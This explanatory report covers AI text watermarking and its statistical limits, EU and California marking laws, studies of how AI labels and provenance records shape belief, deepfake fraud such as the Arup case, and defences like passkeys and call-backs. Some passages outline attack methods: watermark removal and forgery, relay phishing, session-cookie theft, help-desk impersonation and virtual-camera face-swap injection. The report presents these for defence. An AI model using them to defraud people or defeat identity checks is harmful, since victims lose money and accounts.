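If a university tested 1,000 passages of this length, 100 from ChatGPT and 900 written by students, the test would catch about 80 of the ChatGPT passages and wrongly flag about nine of the students' own, so roughly one accusation in ten would be false. If everyone who used ChatGPT had changed a quarter of the words, the test would catch 17 and still wrongly flag nine, so about a third of the accusations would be false. Longer essays give a stronger signal. A stricter threshold would reduce false accusations,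 but the test would then catch even fewer of the short or edited passages.

Better statistics can recover only part of the loss. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) assumed that a share n^(−p) of a text's n tokens keep the watermark after editing. They also assumed that the language model's uncertainty, which is one minus the probability of its most likely token, is n^(−q). They proved that if p + q is more than 1/2, no test does better than guessing as texts get longer. OpenAI's own simple detector eventually succeeds when p + q is less than 1/2. The older Gumbel-max watermark, which Aaronson proposed, can be detected whenever 2p + q is less than 1, which covers more cases.

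In a text of 10,000 tokens with q = 0.3, the most likely token has a probability of about 94% at each step. The boundary for textGrain is then p = 0.2, which means about 16% of the tokens must keep the mark. For Gumbel-max, it is p = 0.35, or about 4%. These numbers only show the scale, because the theorem describes the limit of very long texts and ignores constant factors.

The theorem also assumes that edits are scattered at random and unrelated to the key, and that one of textGrain's design settings stays fixed as texts grow. It concerns a signal that thins out with length. If a fixed share of the tokens keeps the mark and the model's choices stay reasonably open, both p and q are zero, and a long enough text is always detectable. So the result rules out finding faint traces in heavily edited or very predictable text, but it doesn't show that text watermarks fail in general. It also doesn't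 contradict OpenAI's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), that textGrain "matched or exceeded" methods such as SynthID, because the theorem doesn't cover SynthID's tournament.

A more general impossibility argument is that no watermark can withstand everyone who tries to remove it, because someone who can already produce equally good text without a watermark can't be forced to keep one. This assumes they have a comparable unmarked model, or the knowledge and resources to train one. A watermark might still withstand weaker adversaries. In *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, Abdalla and Vershynin (2025) propose one that they describe as unremovable even by an adversary with access to most of the model. But capable unmarked models are common, because anyone who runs an open-weight model controls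 how it chooses words and can leave the watermark out.

Forgery is the more worrying problem for honest writers. According to The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026), Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that others can steal or imitate generative watermarks. If someone plants a false mark in a human text, the tiny false-alarm rates above offer no protection, because they only cover text flagged by chance.

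### Marking becomes a legal duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect (Edwards, 2026, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*). The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July 2026, and the requirement took effect on 2 August. An amending regulation gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

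A code of practice gives companies a recognised way to comply with the Act, and about 190 organisations have signed it. Neither the Act nor the code prescribes a single EU watermark, so a detector for one company's text will usually fail on another's, according to the technology news site Silicon Canals.

Professional users of AI have a separate duty to tell people openly about deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that a provider's invisible mark does not fulfil the user's duty to disclose a deepfake. The text rule does not cover novels or advertisements, or even a news article written entirely by AI if a named human editor has reviewed it and taken responsibility. Such an article may still carry a hidden watermark, so software can recognise it as AI-made even though readers are not told.

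California's AI Transparency Act, or SB 942, covers less content than Article 50 because it leaves out text, but it does more for the public by requiring a free detection tool. Providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users must put a hidden disclosure in what their systems produce and offer the tool for detecting it. Legislators passed the act in 2024, and a later law moved its start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

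### Text marks arrive in August 2026

Anthropic began watermarking text that August, starting with Claude models launched on or after the 2nd. It uses a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it doesn't yet have a reliable way to limit the mark to Europe. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for older models too, though some of these models don't mark text reliably in every configuration. OpenAI followed in October with textGrain for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but at first only for users in the EU. Developers elsewhere could switch it on.

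Several critics objected to Anthropic's watermark within a day, asking whether a grammar check would now get a person's own writing flagged as AI work. Anthropic answered that the mark exists only in words Claude chooses, so light proofreading leaves little or nothing to detect. This answer is convincing for light edits, and it fits the Act, which exempts standard editing such as grammar correction.

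Watermarking is harder to defend for translated text. Suppose a nurse writes a complaint in Portuguese and Claude translates it into English. Claude chooses every English word, so the complaint carries as strong a watermark as one that somebody asked Claude to invent. Masnick (2026), the editor of the website Techdirt, objects that a binary label such as "some AI was used on this" lumps non-native speakers and some disabled users with people who mean to deceive. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* makes a similar point about universities, where some of the best uses of AI leave the same mark as a list of generic tips. OpenAI once gave the stigma for non-native English speakers as a reason to hold back a text watermark, in a statement that Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* reproduces.

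Anthropic replies that a mark shows Claude was probably involved but not whether it wrote the text or heavily edited it, which concedes the critics' point. Even a statistically perfect detector would flag the nurse's complaint, so her protection depends on what the hospital does with the result. It does her little harm if the hospital takes the result as a reason to ask how she wrote the complaint, but automatically rejecting marked complaints shuts out people who can't write English.

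Supporters propose uses that depend less on classifying any single text correctly. The developer Donn Felker argued that watermarks help AI companies keep their models' output out of future training data. A company that wrongly discards some human documents loses very little, so it can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in a disciplinary hearing. Supporters also say watermarks help readers judge whether words reflect a person's thinking, but the translation problem affects this use more. Aaronson accepts that people can remove watermarks with a little effort, but cites a detailed argument by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that they will still do more good than harm.

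Other critics worried about privacy. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, warned about a digital trail attached to private thoughts. Anthropic says the mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Outsiders can do little to check this because only Anthropic has the key.

### Who can check

The investor Bill Gurley complained that a company with the only key to a watermark becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Anthropic promised a detection service, and by December it had one in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, as well as some businesses. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* also starts by giving access to researchers. A student accused of using AI because of a watermark may therefore be unable to repeat the test. Cryptographers have designed text watermarks that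 anyone can check with a public key, like a digital signature, so checking would not depend on the company.

Images and audio are easier for the public to check. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* announced that the company would add SynthID to its images alongside their C2PA records, so that one signal might survive if the other was lost. OpenAI also opened a public tool that checks uploaded images for both signals. It added audio in July, and the tool now accepts PDFs too. If the tool finds no signal, it gives no verdict on whether OpenAI's systems made the file.

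Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October. The detector covers content from four companies, deletes each upload after giving the result, and bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Google said it would soon add support for Apple's models (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). This helps people who would otherwise have to try several tools, but the detector still won't flag a picture from a company outside those four or from an unmarked open-weight model.

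These tools also depend on somebody being suspicious enough to use them. Bonk (2026) reports in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that in August Google began letting users remove the visible mark from AI content while keeping the invisible one. Ball describes the effect on a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark.

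## What labels do to people's beliefs

A hidden watermark or a signed record can affect people's beliefs only after an app turns it into a label they can see. Researchers separately measure whether people notice the label, change their minds about the content, and decide not to share it, because a label can achieve one of these without the others. A label that makes people doubt true and false posts equally lowers belief but leaves them no better at telling the two apart.

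### Noticing, believing and sharing

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments conducted in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with a label in a small banner under the image.

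The labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.25 moves the average person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. In the first experiment, a "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for an "AI-generated" label.

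The "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on people's stated willingness to share. Willingness fell by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. Behaviour on a real platform may differ from these survey answers. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a paper on labelling under EU law, cites two newer studies in which engagement with AI-labelled content fell. Lower engagement would give creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

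There is less evidence on whether people notice labels. Some of Wittenberg's participants said they missed the label at first, even though they saw only one post. People scrolling through a busy feed probably miss labels more often.

People can also understand a label without changing their view of the content. In two experiments with political images, *It Works When It Works* found that labels made people think humans were less involved in creating an image, but did not change how true they thought it was. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for written policy arguments in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, which surveyed 1,601 Americans. Their result is less surprising than the one for images, because an argument for a policy can be equally good whoever wrote it, whereas a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it.

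In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) describes a study in which fake videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake. Fact-checks did not fully restore that support.

### Doubt about true stories

Wittenberg's participants saw only misleading posts, so every drop in belief counted as an improvement. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) included true posts as well. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the EU and the United States each judged 24 posts. Half the posts had genuine photographs and half had AI-generated images, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and a third saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts.

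Participants rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI images when the images were labeled and 82.1% when they were not. But the groups that saw labels also rejected more of the true claims with AI images and accepted more of the false claims with genuine photographs. They seem to have treated a label about the image as a judgment of whether the claim was true.

The researchers measured people's ability to tell true claims from false ones with a score called d′:

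d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero, however trusting or suspicious they are. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For someone equally inclined to answer "true" or "false", that means getting about 58% of answers right instead of 59%. The difference was only just statistically significant, so it is better evidence that labels failed to help than that they did harm.

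Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labeled as AI-generated, people rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants didn't take "AI-generated" to mean "false", but they assumed that AI had produced the whole story. A newspaper that used AI only to translate an article might therefore lose less trust if it labeled the article "translated by AI".

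The effect of AI labels on belief seems to vary by subject. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made British readers rate a policy article as less accurate but had little other effect. According to The Debrief, a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* found that AI labels made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible. The studies also differ in their participants and labels, so the subject may not explain all of the variation.

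### When only some fakes have labels

If a platform labels some fakes, people may assume it has checked everything else. Researchers call this the implied-truth effect. Pennycook and colleagues measured it in 2020 with fact-checkers' warnings on news headlines. On a 0-to-100 scale, the warnings lowered belief in the marked headlines by about 3.2 points and raised belief in unmarked ones by about 1.1.

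Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, looked for the same effect with AI images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events shown had really happened. Two of the three groups saw labels on three of the six AI images.

On the same scale, a label lowered an image's rating by about 9 points, and seeing labels on other images raised the ratings of unlabelled ones by 1.9 points. This rise was 2.4 points for real photographs and 1.1 points for unlabelled AI images, though the 1.1 was not distinguishable from zero. The clearest side effect was therefore a beneficial one, more trust in real photographs. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues had too few participants to be confident that the rise differed between the two kinds of image.

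Suppose a feed has 1,000 pictures, 100 of them fake, and the platform labels 33 of the fakes, which is about the rate Indicator found in its first audit of platforms. Of the 967 unlabelled pictures, 67 are fake, or 6.9%, compared with 10% of the feed before labelling. A viewer is right to trust an unlabelled picture slightly more than before, but a viewer who assumes that every unlabelled picture is real will be wrong about 67 of them.

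The German figures allow a rough calculation. If a platform labels 33 of 100 fakes, the labels remove about 300 points of belief (33 × 9.1) from those fakes, and the side effect adds about 74 points (67 × 1.1) to the unlabelled ones, so belief in fakes still falls overall. If the platform labelled only 10, the labels would remove 91 points and the side effect would add 99. The two effects cancel out when about 11% of fakes are labelled.

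This calculation assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many fakes are labelled, and that every fake matters equally. The second assumption is doubtful because people who want to deceive will choose tools that leave no mark. If each of the 67 unlabelled fakes reached five times as many people as a labelled one, the side effect would add about 370 points and labelling would do more harm than good. Even a platform that labelled every AI image would leave old photographs with false captions unlabelled. In the 24-post experiment, belief in false claims with genuine photographs rose.

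### How people read a provenance record

A provenance record gives people more to judge than a two-word label. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of such records with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the paper's five authors worked for Adobe or the BBC, both of which helped found C2PA. Participants rated the posts in a mock social media feed, then rated them again after the researchers added panels showing each item's provenance record.

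In this experiment, complete records helped people tell honest posts from deceptive ones. Some of the deceptive posts were composites, which combine material from several sources to mislead. The records lowered their perceived accuracy on a five-point scale by 0.92 points for lifestyle subjects and 0.82 for national ones. In feeds where some records were faulty, honest posts with intact records gained 0.20 points.

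Faulty records had the opposite effect on honest posts, lowering their perceived accuracy by 0.45 points when the record was incomplete and by 1.24 when it was invalid. Participants treated a fault in the record as a fault in the picture, yet they rated their own understanding of the panels at 4.1 out of 5. Only two posts had incomplete records and two had invalid ones, so the exact figures may not apply to other posts. But they suggest that news organisations whose software damages records could make readers doubt honest pictures. An app could hide a faulty record to protect honest photographers, but the fault may be the only sign that someone has tampered with the picture.

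In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues report a much larger experiment, run in late 2024 with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway. Participants saw previews of news articles from one outlet that the public trusts highly and one that it trusts little. Some previews had no provenance record, while others had a logo, a few details about the source, or a full record.

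On a seven-point scale, the logo raised trust in the outlet by 0.13 points, the source details by 0.29 and the full record by 0.50. Gains were slightly larger for the less trusted outlets, such as The Sun. The logo alone made no difference in the United States.

All the pictures in this experiment were real, so the results don't show that records help people spot fakes. The researchers supplied any details that were not public and used placeholder text for the edits. Participants could not check any of this, but their trust still rose. A dishonest publisher might get the same benefit from a panel that only looks official, unless the reader's own browser or app checks the signature and displays the panel. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that even a valid record can mislead, because people may take it as proof that the content is true.

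### The liar's dividend

Fakes also give people an excuse to deny genuine recordings. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron called this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, cites an Indian politician who insisted in 2023 that embarrassing audio clips of him were AI-generated. Research teams agreed that at least one of the clips was authentic.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that politicians can gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. Their five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 Americans, used real embarrassing remarks by former politicians and responses the researchers wrote. False claims of misinformation worked well when participants read about the remarks. In the first experiment, about 44% of participants opposed a politician who stayed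 silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician called the story false.

When participants saw the remarks on video, the claim raised support in only one of four comparisons. But Schiff and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2022, when most people had seen little realistic AI video. They later warned that such claims could become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows.

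Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested video again in early 2024 (*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, 2026). They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale.

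This is a large difference, but only about a sixth of it came from a stronger belief that the clip was fake. Most of the rest may reflect the harm done by apologizing for being drunk at work. The experiment shows that lying can work better than confessing, but it doesn't show how much lying helps compared with saying nothing, because it had no group in which the politician stayed silent.

None of these experiments gave participants a signed record, so we don't yet know whether records reduce the liar's dividend. They might, because a fact-check eliminated the politician's gain in another experiment by Schiff and colleagues, and a valid record would give fact-checkers stronger evidence. But many embarrassing recordings come from bystanders or leaks and have no signed record. An invalid record might even help the liar, since Feng's participants lost trust in honest posts when the check failed.

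### Labelling fakes or certifying real pictures

For people scrolling through a feed, the evidence favours labelling content that somebody has checked and found misleading. In Wittenberg's first experiment, "manipulated" and "false" labels lowered both belief and willingness to share. This approach also leaves accurate posts with AI illustrations unlabelled. That may be its main advantage, since a "misleading" label had no stronger effect than an "AI-generated" one in the German experiment. But fact-checkers can review only a small part of what people post.

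Certifying real pictures has better evidence behind it as a tool for publishers, especially distrusted ones, provided that the record reaches the reader intact. It should also suit picture editors and investigators, who have time to open and read the record.

Witnesses without a signing camera have the most to lose, because a bystander's unsigned video could look worse beside a newspaper's signed one. Feng's participants trusted posts with intact records slightly more when other posts in the feed had faulty ones, which suggests that people judge pictures partly by comparison. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists how people respond to a mix of signed and unsigned media as a question that still needs research.

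## Proving identity when faces, voices and messages can be faked

Authentication means checking that a person, device or program is the one it claims to be. People have long done this by recognising a colleague's face or voice. Early in 2024, fraudsters exploited that habit to steal from the British engineering and design firm Arup. An employee in its Hong Kong office got an email from someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that he was the only real person on the call. Fortune (2024) reported that he set aside his initial suspicions and later sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million).

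Police believe the fraudsters made the meeting in advance from public video and audio of the people they impersonated. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator, says nobody on the call interacted with the employee. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week, according to The Standard.

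A phone call to Arup's head office, on a number from the company's own directory, would have stopped the fraud before any money left. The fraud came to light through contact with headquarters, according to a warning from the Macao Government, but by then the money had gone. Even a call after the first transfer would have limited the loss, to about HK$13 million if the transfers were of equal size.

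A direct question during the meeting would also have exposed a recording. That test is weaker now because software can swap a face in live video while an impostor answers.

### How much fraud involves AI

The Arup case is famous partly because it was unusual. Hong Kong police recorded only three fraud cases involving AI deepfakes from January to November 2024, according to the Hong Kong Government.

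Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre reached $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26% from 2024, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a boss, supplier or lawyer to redirect a payment, accounted for $3.05 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4% of all losses, and $632 million of that came from investment scams. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI, with losses of about $30 million.

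These figures are too low, because many victims never report a fraud and many who do can't tell whether the criminal used AI. They also show how well impersonation works without a deepfake. In one of the FBI's cases, home buyers sent more than $449,000 after an email that seemed to come from their lawyers. A call to the lawyers' office would have helped them, but a defence that only detects AI-generated media would not have.

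### How well people recognise fake voices and faces

Cloned voices can pass for the people they imitate. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers' voices with a commercial service and asked 304 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person. The listeners weren't told that some voices were AI-generated. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two real people who had similar voices. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones.

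Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, tested 1,768 people with an online listening game. Players identified 71% of the fakes, about the same as in a similar 2021 game, but only 61% of those from commercial voice services. Accuracy on real recordings fell from 73% in the 2021 game to 64%, which Müller and Choong interpret as growing distrust of genuine speech. However, the real recordings came partly from newer collections and the players were volunteers, which may explain some of the fall. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

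If a finance clerk got 1,000 calls from managers and one was fake, then at the game's accuracy rates the clerk would doubt about 359 of the 999 genuine calls and still have a 29% chance of believing the fake one. A real clerk would be less suspicious than the players, because half the clips in the game were fake and the players knew to expect fakes. The clerk would therefore doubt fewer genuine calls but be more likely to believe the fake one.

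*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller test using scam scripts. Twenty-two people judged whether the voices in calls about subjects such as bank fraud and lottery prizes were human or AI, and only 37.5% of their answers were right. With so few listeners and only two human speakers, the test doesn't show that people generally do worse than chance. The listeners' reasons are more informative, since they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had.

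Results for faces vary more. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on images from five generators. Before participants received any training, their average accuracy on single images ranged from about 57% to 89%, and images from some older generators were the hardest to detect. Images made through OpenAI's GPT-5 were easier, and the two groups that saw them averaged 75% and 82%.

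In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result with celebrities. Participants recognised only 32% of the AI images as fake, and knowing the celebrity's face well did not help. The difference may come from how the images were prepared. Guo and colleagues used the generators' direct output, while Kramer and colleagues adjusted the brightness, colour and blur of each fake to match a real photograph, which a fraudster can also do. Putting two real photographs beside each image raised detection to 56%.

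People did better with video in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), in which 24 participants judged whether the speaker was the person named. They were right 81% of the time but accepted more than a quarter of the fakes. That error rate is far too high for approving a payment of HK$13 million, though it may be acceptable for deciding whether to share a clip.

### How a passkey login works

A website can check a digital signature instead of judging a face or voice. A passkey is a login credential that makes such a signature, using a key pair that works only for the website where the customer created it, such as bank.example.

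To register, the customer logs in the old way and asks to add a passkey. The phone creates a new key pair, stores the secret key with the bank's web address, and sends the public key to the bank. The bank stores the public key with the customer's account.

At the next login, the bank sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once. The browser passes the challenge to the phone, along with the address of the site the browser is connected to. The phone finds the passkey for that address and asks the customer for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, which it checks itself and does not send to the bank. The phone then signs a message containing hashes that tie the message to the challenge and the address. The bank checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and the address is its own.

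Now suppose a criminal builds a perfect copy of the bank's site at bank-login.example and sends the customer there with a convincing email. The phone has no passkey for that address, so it has nothing to sign with. The criminal could fetch a fresh challenge from the real bank and pass it on, but the browser would still report the fake site's address and the phone wouldn't use the bank's key. The attack fails even if the customer doesn't notice the wrong address.

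The same trick works well against a code sent by text message. The customer types the six digits into the fake page, and the criminal's software enters them on the real site a few seconds later. Passkeys also make a stolen copy of the bank's database less useful, since it holds only the customers' public keys.

### What the field data show

Google has some of the best evidence on ordinary logins. In 2019 Doerfler and colleagues, in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined about 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. They measured how often an extra check stopped the attacker. A security key is a small device that signs challenges in the same way as a passkey. Google published these rates:

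| Extra check | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The order of the three methods fits how they work, which is a reason to trust it. But the exact rates are old, and criminals can now buy kits that relay codes to the real site. People who used security keys in 2019 were also probably more careful than average. An attacker who has the password can send phone prompts repeatedly until the owner taps "yes" to make them stop. Some services now ask the owner to type a number shown on the login screen, which prevents a careless tap but not a live relay.

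Microsoft's study of business accounts, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer and colleagues, 2023), found that accounts with a second check had a 99.2% lower risk of compromise than those without. The reduction was 98.6% even when the password had leaked. This was not a randomised trial, and companies that require a second check may also be better protected in other ways, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

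Newer figures for passkeys mostly measure convenience. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, reported that 93% of passkey logins at its participating companies succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. Passkeys made up 26% of the logins. These numbers don't directly measure attacks, and they come from companies that promote passkeys. The success rates still matter for security, because people avoid or switch off a check that keeps locking them out.

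The 2025 digital identity guidelines from NIST, the American standards agency, restrict the use of codes sent over the phone network (SP 800-63-4). At the middle of three security levels, a service must offer at least one login method that resists phishing. At the highest level, everyone must use such a method, with a key that can't be copied off the device. The guidelines bind federal agencies, and many companies follow them voluntarily.

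### Ways round a strong login

Customers lose phones, so every service needs another way for them to log in. Google found in one experiment that 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when asked for it. If a bank lets such a customer log in with an emailed link, a criminal can ignore the passkey and attack the email account. A criminal can also use a fake site to tell customers that passkeys aren't working and ask for their password instead, which works if the real site still accepts passwords. A bank can reduce the danger by having customers register two devices in advance, delaying large payments after an account recovery, and warning the account owner through every contact method it has on file.

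Company help desks are a similar weak point because their job is to let locked-out people back in. The American manufacturer Clorox sued its technology supplier Cognizant in 2025, alleging that help-desk workers gave passwords to a caller and reset his second login check without verifying who he was. Clorox put its losses from the resulting attack at $380 million, and Cognizant disputed its responsibility. By Clorox's account, the caller didn't need to clone a voice because nobody checked his. A safer help desk would call the employee back on the number in the staff records, or ask the employee's manager to confirm the request.

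A criminal can also attack after the customer logs in. At login, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small file that keeps the customer logged in. A criminal who uses malicious software to copy the cookie can take over the session without a passkey. Websites can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner and asking for the passkey again before a payment. A stronger fix ties the cookie to a key inside the customer's computer, so a copy stops working on another machine.

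None of this would have prevented the fraud at Arup, because the employee was authorised to make the transfers. A passkey shows a website which customer is logging in, but it doesn't show an employee who is on a video call. A company can still use passkeys against this kind of fraud by requiring the chief financial officer to approve large payments inside the payment system with the officer's own passkey, so that a request made on a call isn't enough to authorise one.

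### Proving who someone is through a camera

A passkey also can't show who opened the account. A bank that has never met a customer needs identity proofing, which links an applicant to a real, named person. (Proving that someone is human without naming them is a separate problem.) NIST divides proofing into three steps. The provider collects enough information to single out one person, checks that the documents are genuine and match reliable records, and then checks that the applicant is the person the documents describe. Online, the provider often does this last step by comparing the photo on an identity card with a live video of the applicant.

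Criminals had attacked that step before the Arup fraud. According to the Hong Kong Government, a local gang allegedly used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. The loans involved HK$200,000, and police arrested nine people.

A liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Older checks look for presentation attacks, in which someone holds a photograph, screen or mask up to the lens. In an injection attack, the attacker's computer replaces the camera's signal with generated video, so nothing fake appears in front of the lens. Software called a virtual camera does this by making the video look like an ordinary webcam feed. Asking the person to smile or turn stops a simple recording, but an attacker using a live face swap can comply because the fake face copies their movements.

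Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested whether such movements make the fake easier for software to detect. Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with a swapped face fed through a virtual camera. In each session they sat still for two seconds, then made random gestures. A deepfake detector scored every session. A randomly chosen face-swapped session scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine one 88% of the time while the volunteers sat still, and 99% of the time during the gestures.

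Turning the head seemed to help detection, although the sample was too small to be sure. Covering part of the face made one of the two face-swapping tools harder to detect, probably because a setting in that tool kept the hand in front of the fake face. Attackers took longer to complete the gestures, typically 3.6 or 4.0 seconds compared with 3.1 for genuine users, partly because the computer needed time to generate the face.

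The complete system let through about two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. A bank that rejected honest applicants at the same rate would turn away about 1,100 out of 10,000. It would need staff to deal with them, and criminals would try to get referred to the same staff. Six volunteers are too few to predict a bank's real error rate, but enough to show that a bank should test the gestures it asks for against current tools.

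NIST's 2025 guidelines cover injected video as well as masks and photographs. Providers that check people remotely must examine the video for signs of forgery and take technical steps to confirm that it comes from a real camera, such as looking for virtual cameras. Questions about a person's history, such as an old address, no longer count as verification because criminals can find or buy the answers. At the highest level of assurance, the applicant must attend in person and deal with a trained agent. That avoids injected video, but it is slow and costly, and difficult for people who live far from an office.

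### Calling back, second approvals and delays

Several good defences need no new technology. In one, an employee who receives an unusual payment request ends the conversation and calls the supposed sender on a number already in the company's records, not one given in the request. Even if the fraudster has a perfect copy of the manager's voice, the call goes to the real manager. The same method can help reporters, who, as Schellmann and colleagues point out, can no longer be sure who they are interviewing by phone or on Zoom.

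A call-back fails if a criminal controls the real number, for example through SIM swapping, in which the criminal persuades a phone company to move someone's number to another phone. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise. Calling a second contact at the same firm makes this fraud even harder.

Two-person approval requires one employee to enter a payment and another to release it. It protects the company only if the second person checks the request separately. If both people had joined Arup's video call, the fraudsters might have fooled both. The second person should therefore start from the company's records and make the call-back, without relying on the first person's account of the meeting.

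Delaying a payment gives someone time to discover the fraud. In 2025, an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money acted in 3,900 cases. Banks froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take, or 58%. The team had grounds to act in these cases, so the rate for all fraud must be much lower. Delays are most useful for first payments to a new account, where an honest supplier loses little by waiting a day. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold suspicious payments for up to 72 extra hours.

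A delay and a call-back worked together in one FBI case. In March 2025 an FBI team froze an account that had received money from a home buyer in Missouri. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the city's bank whether the payment instructions were valid. They were not, and the city's bank recalled the money.

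Families can agree on a code word to use when a caller claims to be a relative in trouble. They should choose it in person and keep it out of messages and social media. A code word is easy to set up, but a frightened parent may forget to ask for it, and a scammer who hears it once can reuse it. Hanging up and calling the relative is safer if the relative can answer. The FBI counted more than $5 million in losses from such distress calls involving AI in 2025.

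The evidence for these procedures comes mainly from individual cases and from reasoning about how the frauds work, not from randomised trials. It is still fairly persuasive, because a call-back reaches the real person however good the fake is.

### Training people to notice

Many organisations rely on training staff to spot fraudulent messages. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho and colleagues tested such training in a randomised trial of more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. They sent the employees ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months, and assigned each person to either no training or one of several kinds of training that appeared when they clicked on a bad link.

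The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average, or 17 fewer failures per 1,000 emails, and an attacker may need only one failure to get in. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for the least effective message, while about 31% fell for one about holiday policy.

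Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it at once. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may already have been more careful. The trial tested commonly used kinds of training at one health system, so a better course might achieve more.

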